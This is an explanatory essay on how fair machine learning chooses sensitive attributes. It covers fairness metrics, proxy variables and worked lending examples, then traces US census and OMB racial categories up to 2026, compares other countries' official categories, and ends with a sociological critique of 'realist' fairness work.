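# Choosing sensitive attributes in fair machine learning: official categories, legal and ethical criteria, and social construction

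## What a sensitive attribute does in a fairness test

Fair machine learning studies whether statistical models treat groups of people differently and how to correct the models that do. A machine learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and many American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most fairness tests compare groups, such as men and women or different racial groups. Someone has to choose the groups before running the test, and the variable that sorts people into them is called the sensitive attribute.

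Technical papers usually discuss the choice of sensitive attribute only briefly. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, quotes a stock phrase from the literature, "A represents the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)", after which the method proceeds as if it made no difference whether A was race or gender.

### The notation and two metrics

A fairness test of a lending model can be described with four symbols. X stands for the features, the information that goes into the model, such as income, credit history and length of employment. Y is the outcome the lender cares about, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would not. Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the model's prediction, and Ŷ = 1 means that the applicant gets the loan. A is the sensitive attribute, with the values 0 and 1 for two groups. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) strictly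 distinguish features, which are inputs to the model, from attributes, which an analyst checks the model's results against. A variable can be either or both, and overlooking this causes much confusion.

Demographic parity is the simplest metric. A model satisfies it when both groups have the same approval rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the share of group 0 that the model approves. Analysts usually report the difference between the two sides, or their ratio, and allow some departure from equality.

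Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two complaints about this metric that they credit to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. And if the two groups really do repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly. Their own proposal, equality of opportunity, looks only at the people who would repay:

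P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Under this test, applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. A perfect predictor always passes. But the test relies heavily on Y, the recorded outcome, which is often flawed. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) add, in the chapter *Classification* of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that recorded outcomes can reflect existing injustice.

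Hardt and colleagues call metrics of this kind "oblivious". To compute them an analyst needs the columns for Y, Ŷ and A, and needs to know nothing about what the features mean. The same goes for the meaning of A. An analyst could fill that column with race, shoe size or the result of a coin toss, and the arithmetic would run just as smoothly. (Counterfactual fairness, which compares a decision with the one the same person would have received as a member of another group, needs a causal model as well, but it too starts from a chosen A.)

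### Why deleting A from the inputs does not work

Withholding race or sex from a model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not stop it from treating people differently by those attributes, because other features carry the same information. These features are called redundant encodings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the standard example. A lender's training data contain no racial labels, but the model learns to use ZIP code, the American postal code, as a strong predictor of repayment. Because of housing segregation, ZIP code also tracks race, so the model turns away a disproportionate number of Black borrowers, perhaps nearly as many as if it had used race directly.

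No single feature has to reveal much about a person's group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to classify anyone by. A browsing history contains hundreds of such weakly correlated features. Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve within each of two equally large groups, that the group averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the features are independent within each group. The best possible guess at someone's group is then right 54 per cent of the time from one feature, 84 per cent from 100 features, and about 98 per cent from 400. If a sensitive attribute is removed from the data but would have been useful to a model, the model can reconstruct most of it from the remaining features.

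The best-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica nevertheless found that, among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. (The developer, Northpointe, replied with a different metric, on which the scores were equally reliable for both groups.)

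One could go further and delete the stand-ins as well, but that requires a way to recognise them. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes judging each feature by its most revealing value. If the people who share some value of the feature include a high enough proportion of group members, the feature counts as a proxy. The difficulty lies in "high enough". With a flat threshold of 95 per cent, a group that makes up half the population reaches the threshold when the value is 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, the value would have to be about 614 times as common, so the test would miss most proxies for small minorities. Sharma therefore fixes that ratio, B, and works out the threshold T from it and from the group's share of the population, π:

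T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the threshold stays at 95 per cent for the group that makes up half the population and drops to 37 per cent for the group that makes up 3 per cent of it.

A fairness test can't begin until someone has chosen the sensitive attribute, A. Which other variables act as proxies depends on that choice. In the United States, ZIP code is a reasonable proxy for race but a very poor one for sex because, as Wang notes, American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. So a lender that wants to be "unaware" of A still has to choose A and collect data about it, at least to identify its proxies in the other columns.

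### One set of loans, two verdicts

Suppose a lender's model approves 50 of 100 male applicants and 50 of 100 female applicants. With sex as the sensitive attribute A, both groups have a 50% approval rate, so the model satisfies demographic parity exactly.

The same 200 people can also be grouped by birthplace. The model approved 65 of the 100 native-born applicants and 35 of the 100 migrants. With migrant status as A, it fails the test by 30 points, although the applications and decisions are unchanged. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since with groups of 100 its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 17 to 43 points.

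Equality of opportunity can produce the same split. Suppose that 120 of the applicants would repay, and that they divide evenly on both attributes.

| A | Group | Applicants | Approved | Would repay | Approved among those who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 100 | 50 | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Sex | Women | 100 | 50 | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Migrant status | Native-born | 100 | 65 | 60 | 54 (90%) |
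| Migrant status | Migrants | 100 | 35 | 60 | 30 (50%) |

The lender might have a defence. If 80 of the native-born and only 40 of the migrants would repay, and the model approved 60 and 30 of them respectively, then both rates are 75 per cent. The model satisfies equality of opportunity but still fails demographic parity. Which criterion should apply is a serious and common dispute, but it arises here only after someone has chosen migrant status as the sensitive attribute, and an auditor who tested for sex alone would have passed the model.

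A fairness test cannot cover every attribute, because no useful model would pass. If A is whether the model approved a person, the gap in approval rates is 100 points for any model that approves some applicants and refuses others. This grouping is contrived, but there are an enormous number of other ways to divide 200 people, and many of them also produce large gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a related argument by the philosopher Lily Hu that a model that is less than perfectly accurate cannot be calibrated for all the groups to which people belong. Calibration requires a risk score to correspond to the same actual frequency in every group.

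Choosing which groups to compare in a fairness test requires a reason from outside the mathematics. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan find that reason in history. Their definition of discrimination concerns "socially salient categories" that have been a basis for unjustified and systematic mistreatment. Wang thinks the reason must also fit the task, and criticises a popular test of language models that looks for differences by age, gender and race in decisions ranging from approving a loan to going on a date. An age gap in loan approvals might be unjust, but it is hard to see the problem with one in decisions about dating.

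The choice of attribute also affects what happens when an unfair model is corrected. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 methods for making models fairer on five standard datasets, each with two attributes (sex and race in four, sex and age in the fifth). Making a model fairer on one attribute made it less fair on the other in 57.5 per cent of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3 per cent. The loss of fairness was large in 29.1 per cent of scenarios on average. In the loan example, a lender that responded to a complaint about migrants could easily create a gap between men and women that had not existed before.

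People can also choose a sensitive attribute in bad faith. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a model that was right 75 per cent of the time and biased against no one. Some attributes still showed sizeable gaps by chance, so a critic or a defender of the model could have picked an attribute that supported their case. Meding and Hagendorff then examined a model that predicts how much healthcare people use, trained on an American medical survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes. On equality of opportunity, the gap by race was 12.1 points, with a confidence interval that just excluded zero. After a standard correction for 134 comparisons, the interval ran from 33.4 points in one direction to 9.3 in the other, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

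The correction is statistically sound, but it can also be used to hide discrimination. A company that would rather find nothing can test 134 attributes, widen every interval accordingly and dismiss a racial gap as noise. Meding and Hagendorff's main advice is safer. They recommend fixing the list of attributes before looking at the results, on the basis of a hypothesis, ethical principles and regulation. This prevents people from choosing attributes to get the result they want, but it doesn't settle which principles or whose regulations to use.

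### Four words for A

Papers often use the terms sensitive, protected, demographic and social attribute interchangeably for A. Chen and colleagues write that protected attributes are "also known as sensitive attributes". Wang argues that this loose usage is harmless when the choice of group doesn't matter, but causes problems in work on law or privacy because the terms have different origins.

"Sensitive" is a privacy term, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation uses for personal data such as genetic, biometric and religious information and trade union membership. "Protected" is a legal term whose coverage varies by country and by area of life, so a trait may be protected in housing but not in hiring. "Demographic" comes from the study of populations, but marketers also use it for hobbies and the number of children in a household. Sociologists use "social" for attributes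 that social practice has shaped, such as race, gender and sometimes age. The four terms do not always cover the same attributes. According to Wang, genetic information is sensitive and protected, but neither demographic nor social.

A compliance officer who reads "sensitive" in the privacy sense may conclude that the company should not collect A, which would make the fairness test impossible. It is clearer to use "sensitive attribute" for any variable an analyst puts in column A, and "protected characteristic" for a trait on which a law forbids discrimination in some area of life. A sensitive attribute need not be a protected characteristic. Wang observes that Indian law has no specific safeguards for age, for example, but an analyst in India can still test a model for gaps between young and old.

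### Which attribute, which groups, and who does the sorting

Naming the attribute is only part of the choice. Mitchell and colleagues describe the mapping from attributes to groups as a decision in its own right, and a "highly context-specific" one. In the loan example somebody preferred migrant status to age or religion, and then had to decide what would count as a group. Suppose that 50 of the 100 migrants came from neighbouring countries and 50 from further away, and that the model approved 30 of the former and 5 of the latter. Against the native-born rate of 65 per cent, the first group is 5 points behind and the second is 55 points behind. The single figure of 30 describes neither. (Attributes also combine, so a gap may fall mainly on migrant women.)

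Somebody also has to place each applicant in a group. Applicants might state their own birthplace, or the lender might guess it from their surnames. If the guess is wrong for a random 20 people in each group, the recorded approval rates become 59 and 41 per cent, and misclassification alone shrinks the gap from 30 points to 18. Lenders face this problem in practice because, according to Sharma, they rarely observe protected traits and usually have to estimate them.

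Even when labels look official, someone produced them. For its analysis of COMPAS, ProPublica took each defendant's race from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which used the categories black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American and had marked 343 people as "Other". In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) complain that the long debate over bias in COMPAS largely ignored how the sheriff's office had produced those labels.

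## Where the categories in fairness datasets come from

The race column in an American dataset usually comes from a form that a public body designed for purposes other than testing algorithms. An enumerator, a sheriff's deputy or the person being described picks a label from a short list, and years later a researcher uses that label as the sensitive attribute, A. The federal government wrote most of these lists, or the lists they were copied from, and has revised them many times.

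### Race in the American census

The United States has recorded race in every census since the first, in 1790. Census-takers that year counted free white people, "all other free persons" and slaves. They had to separate the groups because the Constitution counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in Congress. Benthall and Haynes recount that a 1790 law also allowed only a "free white person" to become a naturalised citizen.

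The census question on race has changed often. *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity*, by Census Bureau officials Jensen and Jones, traces the changes group by group. The 1850 census introduced "mulatto" for people of mixed Black and white ancestry. The 1890 census added "quadroon" for people with one-quarter Black ancestry and "octoroon" for those with one-eighth, but officials dropped both after that count because the data were not very accurate. The census dropped "mulatto" in 1900, restored it in 1910 and removed it permanently in 1930, when the instructions to enumerators adopted the one-drop rule, which classified anyone with any Black ancestry as "Negro".

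If every census enumerator followed the rules, the racial category of a free woman born in 1849 with one Black grandparent changed four times, though her ancestry did not. She was recorded as mulatto through 1880, quadroon in 1890, Negro in 1900, mulatto again in 1910 and 1920, and Negro in 1930, when she was about 80.

The census categories for other groups have changed too. "Hindu" and "Korean" became races in 1920 and were dropped from the form in 1950, though "Korean" came back in 1970. "Mexican" was a race in 1930. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, a man born in Punjab, because he was Caucasian but not white. The broad category "Asian" is recent. In 1970 the Census Bureau still published its results for White, Negro and "Other Race", and it first combined its counts of the Asian nationalities in 1980.

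According to Jensen and Jones, officials' underlying purpose in counting mixed ancestry among Black Americans seems to have been exclusion, while among American Indians it was to measure assimilation and "ultimately erase the population".

Who assigns race in the census has also changed. For most of the census's history, marshals or enumerators recorded race, usually by looking at the person. In 1960 the bureau began mailing forms to households, and from then on most people classified themselves. A fairness analyst who compares racial groups from before and after 1960 is therefore comparing what officials saw with what people reported.

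### Directive 15 and civil rights enforcement

The categories in most American datasets today come from Statistical Policy Directive 15, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 1977. Federal agencies needed common categories to enforce the civil rights laws of the 1960s. To judge whether an employer hires too few Black workers, for example, an agency compares the employer's staff with the local workforce, and both counts have to use the same categories. The directive's racial labels were much the same as those the state had once used to decide who could be enslaved or naturalised.

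The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) reports that the 1977 list had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and, separately, two ethnicities (of Hispanic origin or not). A person of mixed background went into the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", so their official race depended on how other people saw them.

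In 1997, OMB revised the directive to make self-identification the preferred method, while allowing observers to classify people where that was more practical. The revision also split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two and let people choose more than one race, which the census first allowed in 2000. By 2020 the census form had six race categories, including "Some Other Race". Respondents can tick one or more, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible answers, not counting the separate question on Hispanic origin.

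This complicates fairness tests because demographic parity, in its usual form, requires every applicant to be in exactly one group. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants who ticked only White, 40 of 100 who ticked only Black, and 10 of 20 who ticked both. If the analyst leaves out the last 20, the gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points. Counting them in both groups, which OMB calls "alone or in combination", changes the rates to 58.3 and 41.7 per cent and reduces the gap to 16.7 points. OMB also permits a single "multiracial" group, but warns that it can include more than half of the people who identify as American Indian or Pacific Islander.

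### The 2024 revision

Asking about Hispanic origin separately from race never worked well. Many Latinos did not see themselves in any of the listed races, so they left the race question blank or ticked "Some Other Race". In 2020 that category was the second-largest racial group after White, at 15.1 per cent of the US population, including people who also ticked another race.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the separate questions on race and ethnicity with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" The new question has seven minimum categories: White, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, Hispanic or Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African. People can tick as many as they like, and agencies must normally collect finer detail too, such as Haitian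 or Vietnamese. The evidence for the change came largely from a 2015 Census Bureau trial covering 1.2 million housing units, with about 75,000 follow-up interviews on how people understood the questions and preferred to identify.

OMB describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" and says that it is not attempting to define race biologically or genetically. It forbids agencies to use them to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. It prefers self-reported data, but where self-report is impossible, an agency may ask someone who knows the person, match existing records or rely on an observer's judgement. Agencies must document the collection method when they produce statistics and make that record available to anyone who uses the data, but few machine learning datasets include such a record.

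The new Middle Eastern or North African category can change the result of an audit, because the 1997 standard classified these people as White. If a lender approves 540 of 900 applicants of European descent (60 per cent) and 40 of 100 applicants of Middle Eastern descent (40 per cent), an auditor using the old categories sees a single White group with an approval rate of 58 per cent. The auditor misses the 20-point gap, and the lender looks slightly better in comparisons between White applicants and groups with lower approval rates.

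Some critics of the revision also wanted good racial data. In comments to OMB, they objected that a combined question treats Hispanic identity as a race, and feared that many Afro-Latinos would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and not be counted as Black. Most comments on the subject supported the change. OMB adopted it, but listed how to count Afro-Latinos accurately among the problems that still need research.

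### Where the revision stands in late 2026

The 2024 standard is still in force, but the government is applying it slowly and may drop questions about race from the census. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) gave agencies six more months, until 28 September 2029, to make their existing forms comply. In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) postponed the agencies' action plans for the second time, to March 2027.

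Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but the most important one, the Census Bureau, has dropped its plan to do so. In *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024), the bureau promised to use the new categories in the 2027 round of its largest survey. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, it said it would keep the 1997 standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). An auditor may therefore soon have loan records that include a Middle Eastern or North African group but no matching racial category in the survey that describes the local population.

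In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed a much larger change. The 2030 census would not ask about race or ethnicity, for the first time since 1790. The Bureau wrote that the count "should be colorblind" and gave race as an example of an immaterial personal characteristic. The public could comment until 13 October. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), Congress has the final say over the census, a legal challenge is likely, and a new administration taking office in 2029 could reverse the plan. In mid-November it was still a proposal, as was a separate plan to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers, which cover roughly 50 million people (Grossi, 2026, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*).

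Supporters and opponents of the categories largely agree that civil rights enforcement depends on them, but disagree about whether that enforcement is good. Civil rights groups want the categories because without them it is hard to prove discrimination or contest an electoral map. A paper from the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, who now runs OMB, calls the directive the foundation of "state-sanctioned racism", as quoted by Talking Points Memo. It argues that nobody can set racial targets or defend racially drawn districts in court without an official scheme for sorting people.

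The outcome matters even to algorithm auditors who never consult census tables, because most government and private sample surveys use the census as a benchmark. Common methods for estimating a borrower's race from surname and address also use census data directly.

### Countries that record something else

France has no official racial categories, which limits what fairness tests can compare. Article 1 of its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion, and its 1978 data protection law bars processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of discrimination could use objective data but could not rest on ethnic origin or race. Official statisticians record nationality and place of birth, and some surveys ask where people's parents were born. An auditor in France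 can compare immigrants with non-immigrants, or perhaps the children of immigrants with everyone else. Such data do not distinguish a Black applicant from a white applicant if both have parents born in Lyon, though a landlord or employer would see a difference.

The French position rests on a serious argument that when a state sorts citizens by race, it lends its authority to those categories. But a model can still use French addresses and surnames as proxies for race, and without a race column an auditor has much less data to check the model with.

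According to Jensen and Jones, Australia dropped its race question after the 1976 census, largely because of public feeling about the concept of race. It still asks about Indigenous status, ancestry, birthplace, language and religion, and statisticians use the answers as proxies. Canada asks people to choose from a list that includes White, South Asian, Chinese, Black and Arab. It then uses the answers to identify "visible minorities", defined as people, other than Aboriginal peoples, who are "non-Caucasian in race or non-White".

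Suppose a woman and her parents were born in the country where she lives, but her four grandparents came from Lebanon. In the United States, she is White under the 1997 standard and Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 one. In Canada, she would probably count as a visible minority. In Australia, she could report Lebanese ancestry. In France, records of nationality, birthplace and parents' birthplace would not show her Lebanese ancestry. If a multinational lender treated women like her badly in all four countries, an audit using official categories might detect it in some and miss it in others.

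### From a sheriff's office to a benchmark

A dataset's categories depend on the agency that recorded the data as well as on national standards. The COMPAS data, the most famous in the field, came from a county jail system. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the risk scores of people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then matched them to court records to see who had been charged again. For race, it used the sheriff's office's classification.

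That classification resembles the federal one, but the sheriff's office treated "Hispanic" as an alternative to "black" and "white", while the federal standard then in force made Hispanic origin a separate question. A Black defendant of Dominican descent could be both Black and Hispanic in the census but only one or the other in the sheriff's records. In describing its method, ProPublica did not explain whether deputies had asked defendants for their race, judged it by sight or copied it from an earlier record. If deputies entered some Hispanic defendants as white, then the error rate for white defendants in the COMPAS debate includes errors for Hispanic defendants, and reanalyzing the scores would not reveal this.

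ProPublica then published the file, and other researchers could download it without knowing much about Broward County. ProPublica's main analysis covered 6,172 defendants, of whom 3,175 were Black and 2,103 white. Many fairness methods need A to have two values, which gives researchers a reason to keep only those two groups and delete the other 894 people, about one in seven. They then code the race that a deputy recorded to identify someone in custody as 0 or 1 and use it to test a new algorithm.

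Adult, another popular benchmark, comes directly from the Census Bureau's data for 1994. The usual task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The dataset has no column for Hispanic origin. One of its five race values is "Asian-Pac-Islander", a category that OMB created in 1977 and abolished in 1997, so researchers who test new methods on Adult today are still using a racial classification that the government has given up.

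### How fairness researchers chose racial categories

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argued that researchers often adopted racial categories with little attention to where they came from or whether they suited the task. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) checked how far this was true in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*. They took every paper from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, the leading conference on fairness in computing, and kept those whose abstracts used words such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" and whose text dealt with race. After they removed five short abstracts, 60 papers remained. Abdu read them line by line and coded how each one described race, what categories it used and what reasons it gave.

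Of the 60 papers, 36 formalised race in some way, and 24 of those used specific categories. These 24 papers used 14 different schemas, none of which exactly matched that of the US census. Only 13 papers gave any reason for their choice.

Twenty-seven papers nevertheless described race in terms of legal protection, though the boundaries between races often came from sources other than the law. Abdu and colleagues conclude that the values of computer science, such as a preference for methods that work on any data, shaped the categories as much as legal frameworks did. They also found papers that shifted between notions of race within a single analysis.

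The reasons that authors did give were mostly practical. One was data availability, meaning that they used the labels the dataset already had. This is hard to avoid, but it leaves the choice of categories to whoever designed the original form, which for COMPAS was a sheriff's office in Florida.

Another reason was that the algorithm could handle only two groups. A method that equalises one rate with another needs A = 0 and A = 1, so researchers had to drop some groups or merge them, typically into "white" and "non-white". Merging can hide disparities. If a lender approves 50 per cent of white applicants, 70 per cent of one non-white group and 30 per cent of another of the same size, the merged data show a 50 per cent approval rate for both white and non-white applicants.

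Some authors cited sample size, which is a stronger reason to simplify the categories. ProPublica's main analysis included 11 Native American defendants. If about half of them received a high score, the 95 per cent margin of error on that rate is roughly 30 percentage points either way, compared with less than 2 for the 3,175 Black defendants. An analyst can't say much about the smaller group from such data. But deleting 11 people or relabelling them "other" is still a choice that readers need to know about. OMB sensibly requires its own agencies to label a merged group with the names of the categories it contains, not as "other".

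The study's sample comes from a single conference, and one person did the coding. Its authors acknowledge these limits and make no claim about papers outside the sample. A choice without a stated reason is not necessarily a bad one. The counts establish that, in the field's early years, readers could seldom tell why a paper had divided people as it did.

### Which attributes researchers study and which they ignore

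In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) asked which protected characteristics, unlike race, the field was leaving out altogether. They examined 142 publications that used 36 tabular datasets, and counted each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment, for a total of 280. For comparison, they listed the traits protected by eight legal sources, which range from American fair lending law to Africa's regional human rights charter and the United Nations' Universal Declaration.

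A trait's legal status evidently does little to explain how much attention it gets in fairness work. All eight sources protect religion in some form, but none of the 36 datasets recorded it or any other belief or opinion. Disability and health conditions appeared in three datasets, but no experiment used them as a sensitive attribute. Only four of the eight sources protect age, yet it is a standard attribute in fairness work and one of the three that Chen and colleagues tested.

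Part of the explanation is that the data are hard to obtain. The GDPR restricts the collection of information about religion and health, and American disability law limits what employers may ask. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American lenders to report data that regulators can use to look for discrimination, but it does not cover religion. Many censuses also omit religion. Simson and colleagues argue that testing for racial discrimination is not enough, because racial and religious discrimination can compound each other and because American racial data are a poor guide to the treatment of Muslims when people from the Middle East count as White. Some researchers might still expect tests for racial discrimination to pick up much religious discrimination, since congregations are often racially similar.

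Datasets often include socioeconomic information, but researchers rarely treat it as sensitive, so a scarcity of data does not explain why poverty is overlooked. Researchers usually use this information for other purposes. In the Adult dataset, income is the outcome Y that the model predicts, and in credit scoring, wealth is an ordinary input. Simson and colleagues suspect that attitudes also contribute, since many people see poverty as a reflection of merit and so do not consider a gap between rich and poor unfair.

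In 47 of the 280 experiments (17 per cent), the publication and its code did not give enough information for even an educated guess about which attributes were treated as protected, so nobody can use them to repeat the fairness tests.

These habits tend to persist because a researcher with a new method has to show that it outperforms the old ones, which means running it on the same datasets with the same attributes. Simson and colleagues cite a finding that papers at two fairness conferences mentioned race and gender about ten times as often as religion, disability, socioeconomic status or sexual orientation. Their corpus builds on an earlier survey of datasets, so it covers roughly the same period of research as the FAccT sample, and newer work may be more careful. But Wang was still quoting "race or gender" as the field's stock example in 2025, which is some sign of continuity.

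Research on language models suggests that researchers may study more groups when they don't depend on the attributes recorded in benchmark datasets. To test a language model for prejudice against Muslims, a researcher can write sentences that mention Muslims and examine the replies, even if no census or sheriff's office has recorded anyone's religion. Several research teams have done this and found bias. In their 2024 survey, Simson and colleagues knew of no comparable fairness research on whether algorithms deny Muslims loans or jobs.

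## The realist approach: judging algorithms by institutional categories

Most fairness researchers take a column such as race or sex from an existing dataset and use it to judge the algorithm. In *From Reality to World* (2022), Jean-Marie John-Mathews, Dominique Cardon and Christine Balagué call this approach "realist", because researchers criticise and repair algorithms using categories that institutions have already established.

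A realist in this sense judges algorithms by the racial categories in official use, and can do so while believing that race is entirely a social invention rather than a biological fact. The Office of Management and Budget takes a similar position on its own categories. The term "realist" comes from Luc Boltanski, a French sociologist who studies how people criticise and defend social arrangements.

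### Reality, world and tests

Boltanski (2011), in *On Critique*, separates "reality" from "world". Reality is the part of social life that institutions have stabilised through job titles, diplomas, legal definitions and statistics. World is "everything that is the case", in the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase. It includes whatever happens to people, whether or not any institution has a name for it, and it changes constantly. Boltanski compares the distinction with the economist Frank Knight's contrast between risk, which can be given a probability, and uncertainty, which can't.

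In the interview *The Fragility of Reality*, Boltanski, Rennes and Susen (2014) illustrate the distinction between reality and the world with a river where a man fishes, children paddle, farmers discharge liquid manure and ecologists take samples. When the situation becomes untenable, someone has to settle what the river is for, and usually an institution does so by declaring it a fishing river or a pool for children. That declaration belongs to reality, while everything that happens in the water, including what the declaration leaves out, belongs to the world.

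Institutions also sort people through what Boltanski calls reality tests. Exams, sports contests and job competitions are all reality tests, because each has a recognised procedure by which people show what they can do and get a place or a rank. The results are unequal, so people need a reason to accept them as fair.

Critics can attack such a test in two ways. Reformist critics accept the test but object to how it works in practice, as when a recruitment process that claims to be egalitarian turns out to discriminate. Radical critics reject the test itself, or the order it belongs to, as in the interviewers' example of a demand to abolish wage labour.

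Boltanski thinks that reformist criticism implicitly accepts the practice it criticises. A candidate who demands a fair exam, for example, concedes that an exam is the right way to choose. Radical criticism avoids this concession but is harder to get across, because it draws on experiences that have no official name and that other people can dismiss as oversensitivity or paranoia. He gives the example of gay people, who for centuries endured insults in near secrecy. Novels, plays and paintings first conveyed the experience, then a movement claimed public recognition, and eventually homophobia could be defined in law as a crime. A category that is official today may therefore have started as a grievance that no institution recognised.

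### An algorithm as a reality test

John-Mathews and colleagues argue that an algorithm ranking job candidates or scoring borrowers is also a reality test. They describe it with three "spaces", which run from the features X to the prediction Ŷ in the notation used so far.

| Space | Contents | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Observed space | The recorded inputs, X | Gender, qualifications, past jobs |
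| Hypothesis space | The ideal qualities the designer wants to select for | Intelligence, motivation, competence |
| Decision space | The model's output, Ŷ | A score, a rank or an offer |

The hypothesis space exists only in the designer's mind. Personnel files have no column for motivation, so the designer has to use recorded variables in its place, perhaps the number of years someone stayed in their last job. Because these variables have names and meanings, people can argue about the model. They can object that short stays reflect temporary contracts and are a poor measure of motivation, or ask whether the model treats Black and white candidates of equal competence alike.

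The parallel with Boltanski is explicitly an analogy, and it fits some algorithms better than others. Unlike someone sitting an exam, a borrower whose bank scores old transactions may not know that a test took place.

### Why they call fairness criticism realist

The three authors give two reasons. Critics of unfair algorithms mostly rely on two protected categories, race and gender, and use statistics to compare how an algorithm treats the groups within them. A typical target is the hiring tool Amazon was developing in 2015, which learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked women down. To make this complaint, a critic needs the categories "men" and "women" and a shared understanding that the two should do about equally well.

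The first ground describes a habit that Simson and colleagues' counts of what researchers study largely support, though they show age as a third commonly studied attribute. But if researchers started testing for religion and disability, their criticism would be just as realist, because it would still compare official groups. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second ground. Even that ground needs a condition, since an analyst can also compute approval rates for groups that a computer has found in the data and that no institution has defined.

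The thesis does not hold for all fairness criticism. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* asks who is classifying people and for what purpose, and so questions the categories themselves. It also cites J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who argues that people should reject the idea of putting human beings in cages, not only contest how algorithms define protected classes. This abolitionist position is radical criticism in Boltanski's terms, and a risk score with equal error rates would not satisfy it.

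Such objections are common outside computer science. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the human sciences, found 20 humanities articles that fault fairness work for missing the complexity of social life, for example by reducing people's experiences to quantifiable categories. Ten argued that technical fairness practices reproduce existing hierarchies. So the realist label fits people who build and apply fairness metrics much better than it fits their critics.

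Benbouzid (2022), a sociologist of statistics, describes the same field in apparently opposite terms in *L'équité dans la machine*, calling fairness researchers de facto constructivists who have abandoned realism. He means realism about measurement, the view that bias is a deviation from a truth that exists independently of whoever measures it. Fairness researchers can't easily hold that view, because the recorded "truth" may itself be a product of injustice. Even the developers of Predpol, a company that sold crime prediction software to police forces, accepted that biased predictions affect later arrests and so contaminate the next round of training data. The two descriptions are compatible, because a researcher can regard both the data and the racial categories as human constructions and still use those categories to compare error rates.

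### Realist fairness engineering

Once critics have shown a gap between official groups, engineers can try to close it. John-Mathews and colleagues call this realist fairness engineering. The data scientist first chooses a metric that suits the setting, such as demographic parity or equality of opportunity, because the metrics often conflict and no model can satisfy all of them. The data scientist then corrects the model before, during or after training.

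Correction before training changes the data. Suppose that a lender's past records mark 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women as good borrowers. One common method weights the records so that some count more than others. Here, each record of a good female borrower or a bad male borrower would count as 1.25 records, and each of the others as about 0.83. Both sexes would then have 50 good and 50 bad borrowers in the weighted data, so the model would no longer learn that women are worse risks on average.

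Correction during training changes what the computer tries to minimise. An ordinary model minimises its error. A corrected one might minimise

error + λ × gap

where "gap" is the difference in approval rates between the groups and λ (lambda) is a number that the developer picks. Take one candidate model with 10 per cent error and a 20-point gap, and another with 12 per cent error and a 5-point gap. With λ = 0.1 the first has the lower total, 0.120 against 0.125. With λ = 0.2 the second does, 0.130 against 0.140. The switch comes at about 0.13, the point at which the developer would accept one more point of error to remove 7.5 points of gap. That is a moral judgement, though in the code it looks like any other setting.

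Correction after training leaves the model alone and changes the decisions. The lender might approve men with scores above 620 and women with scores above 600, if those cut-offs equalise the chosen rate. (Whether the law allows this is another matter.)

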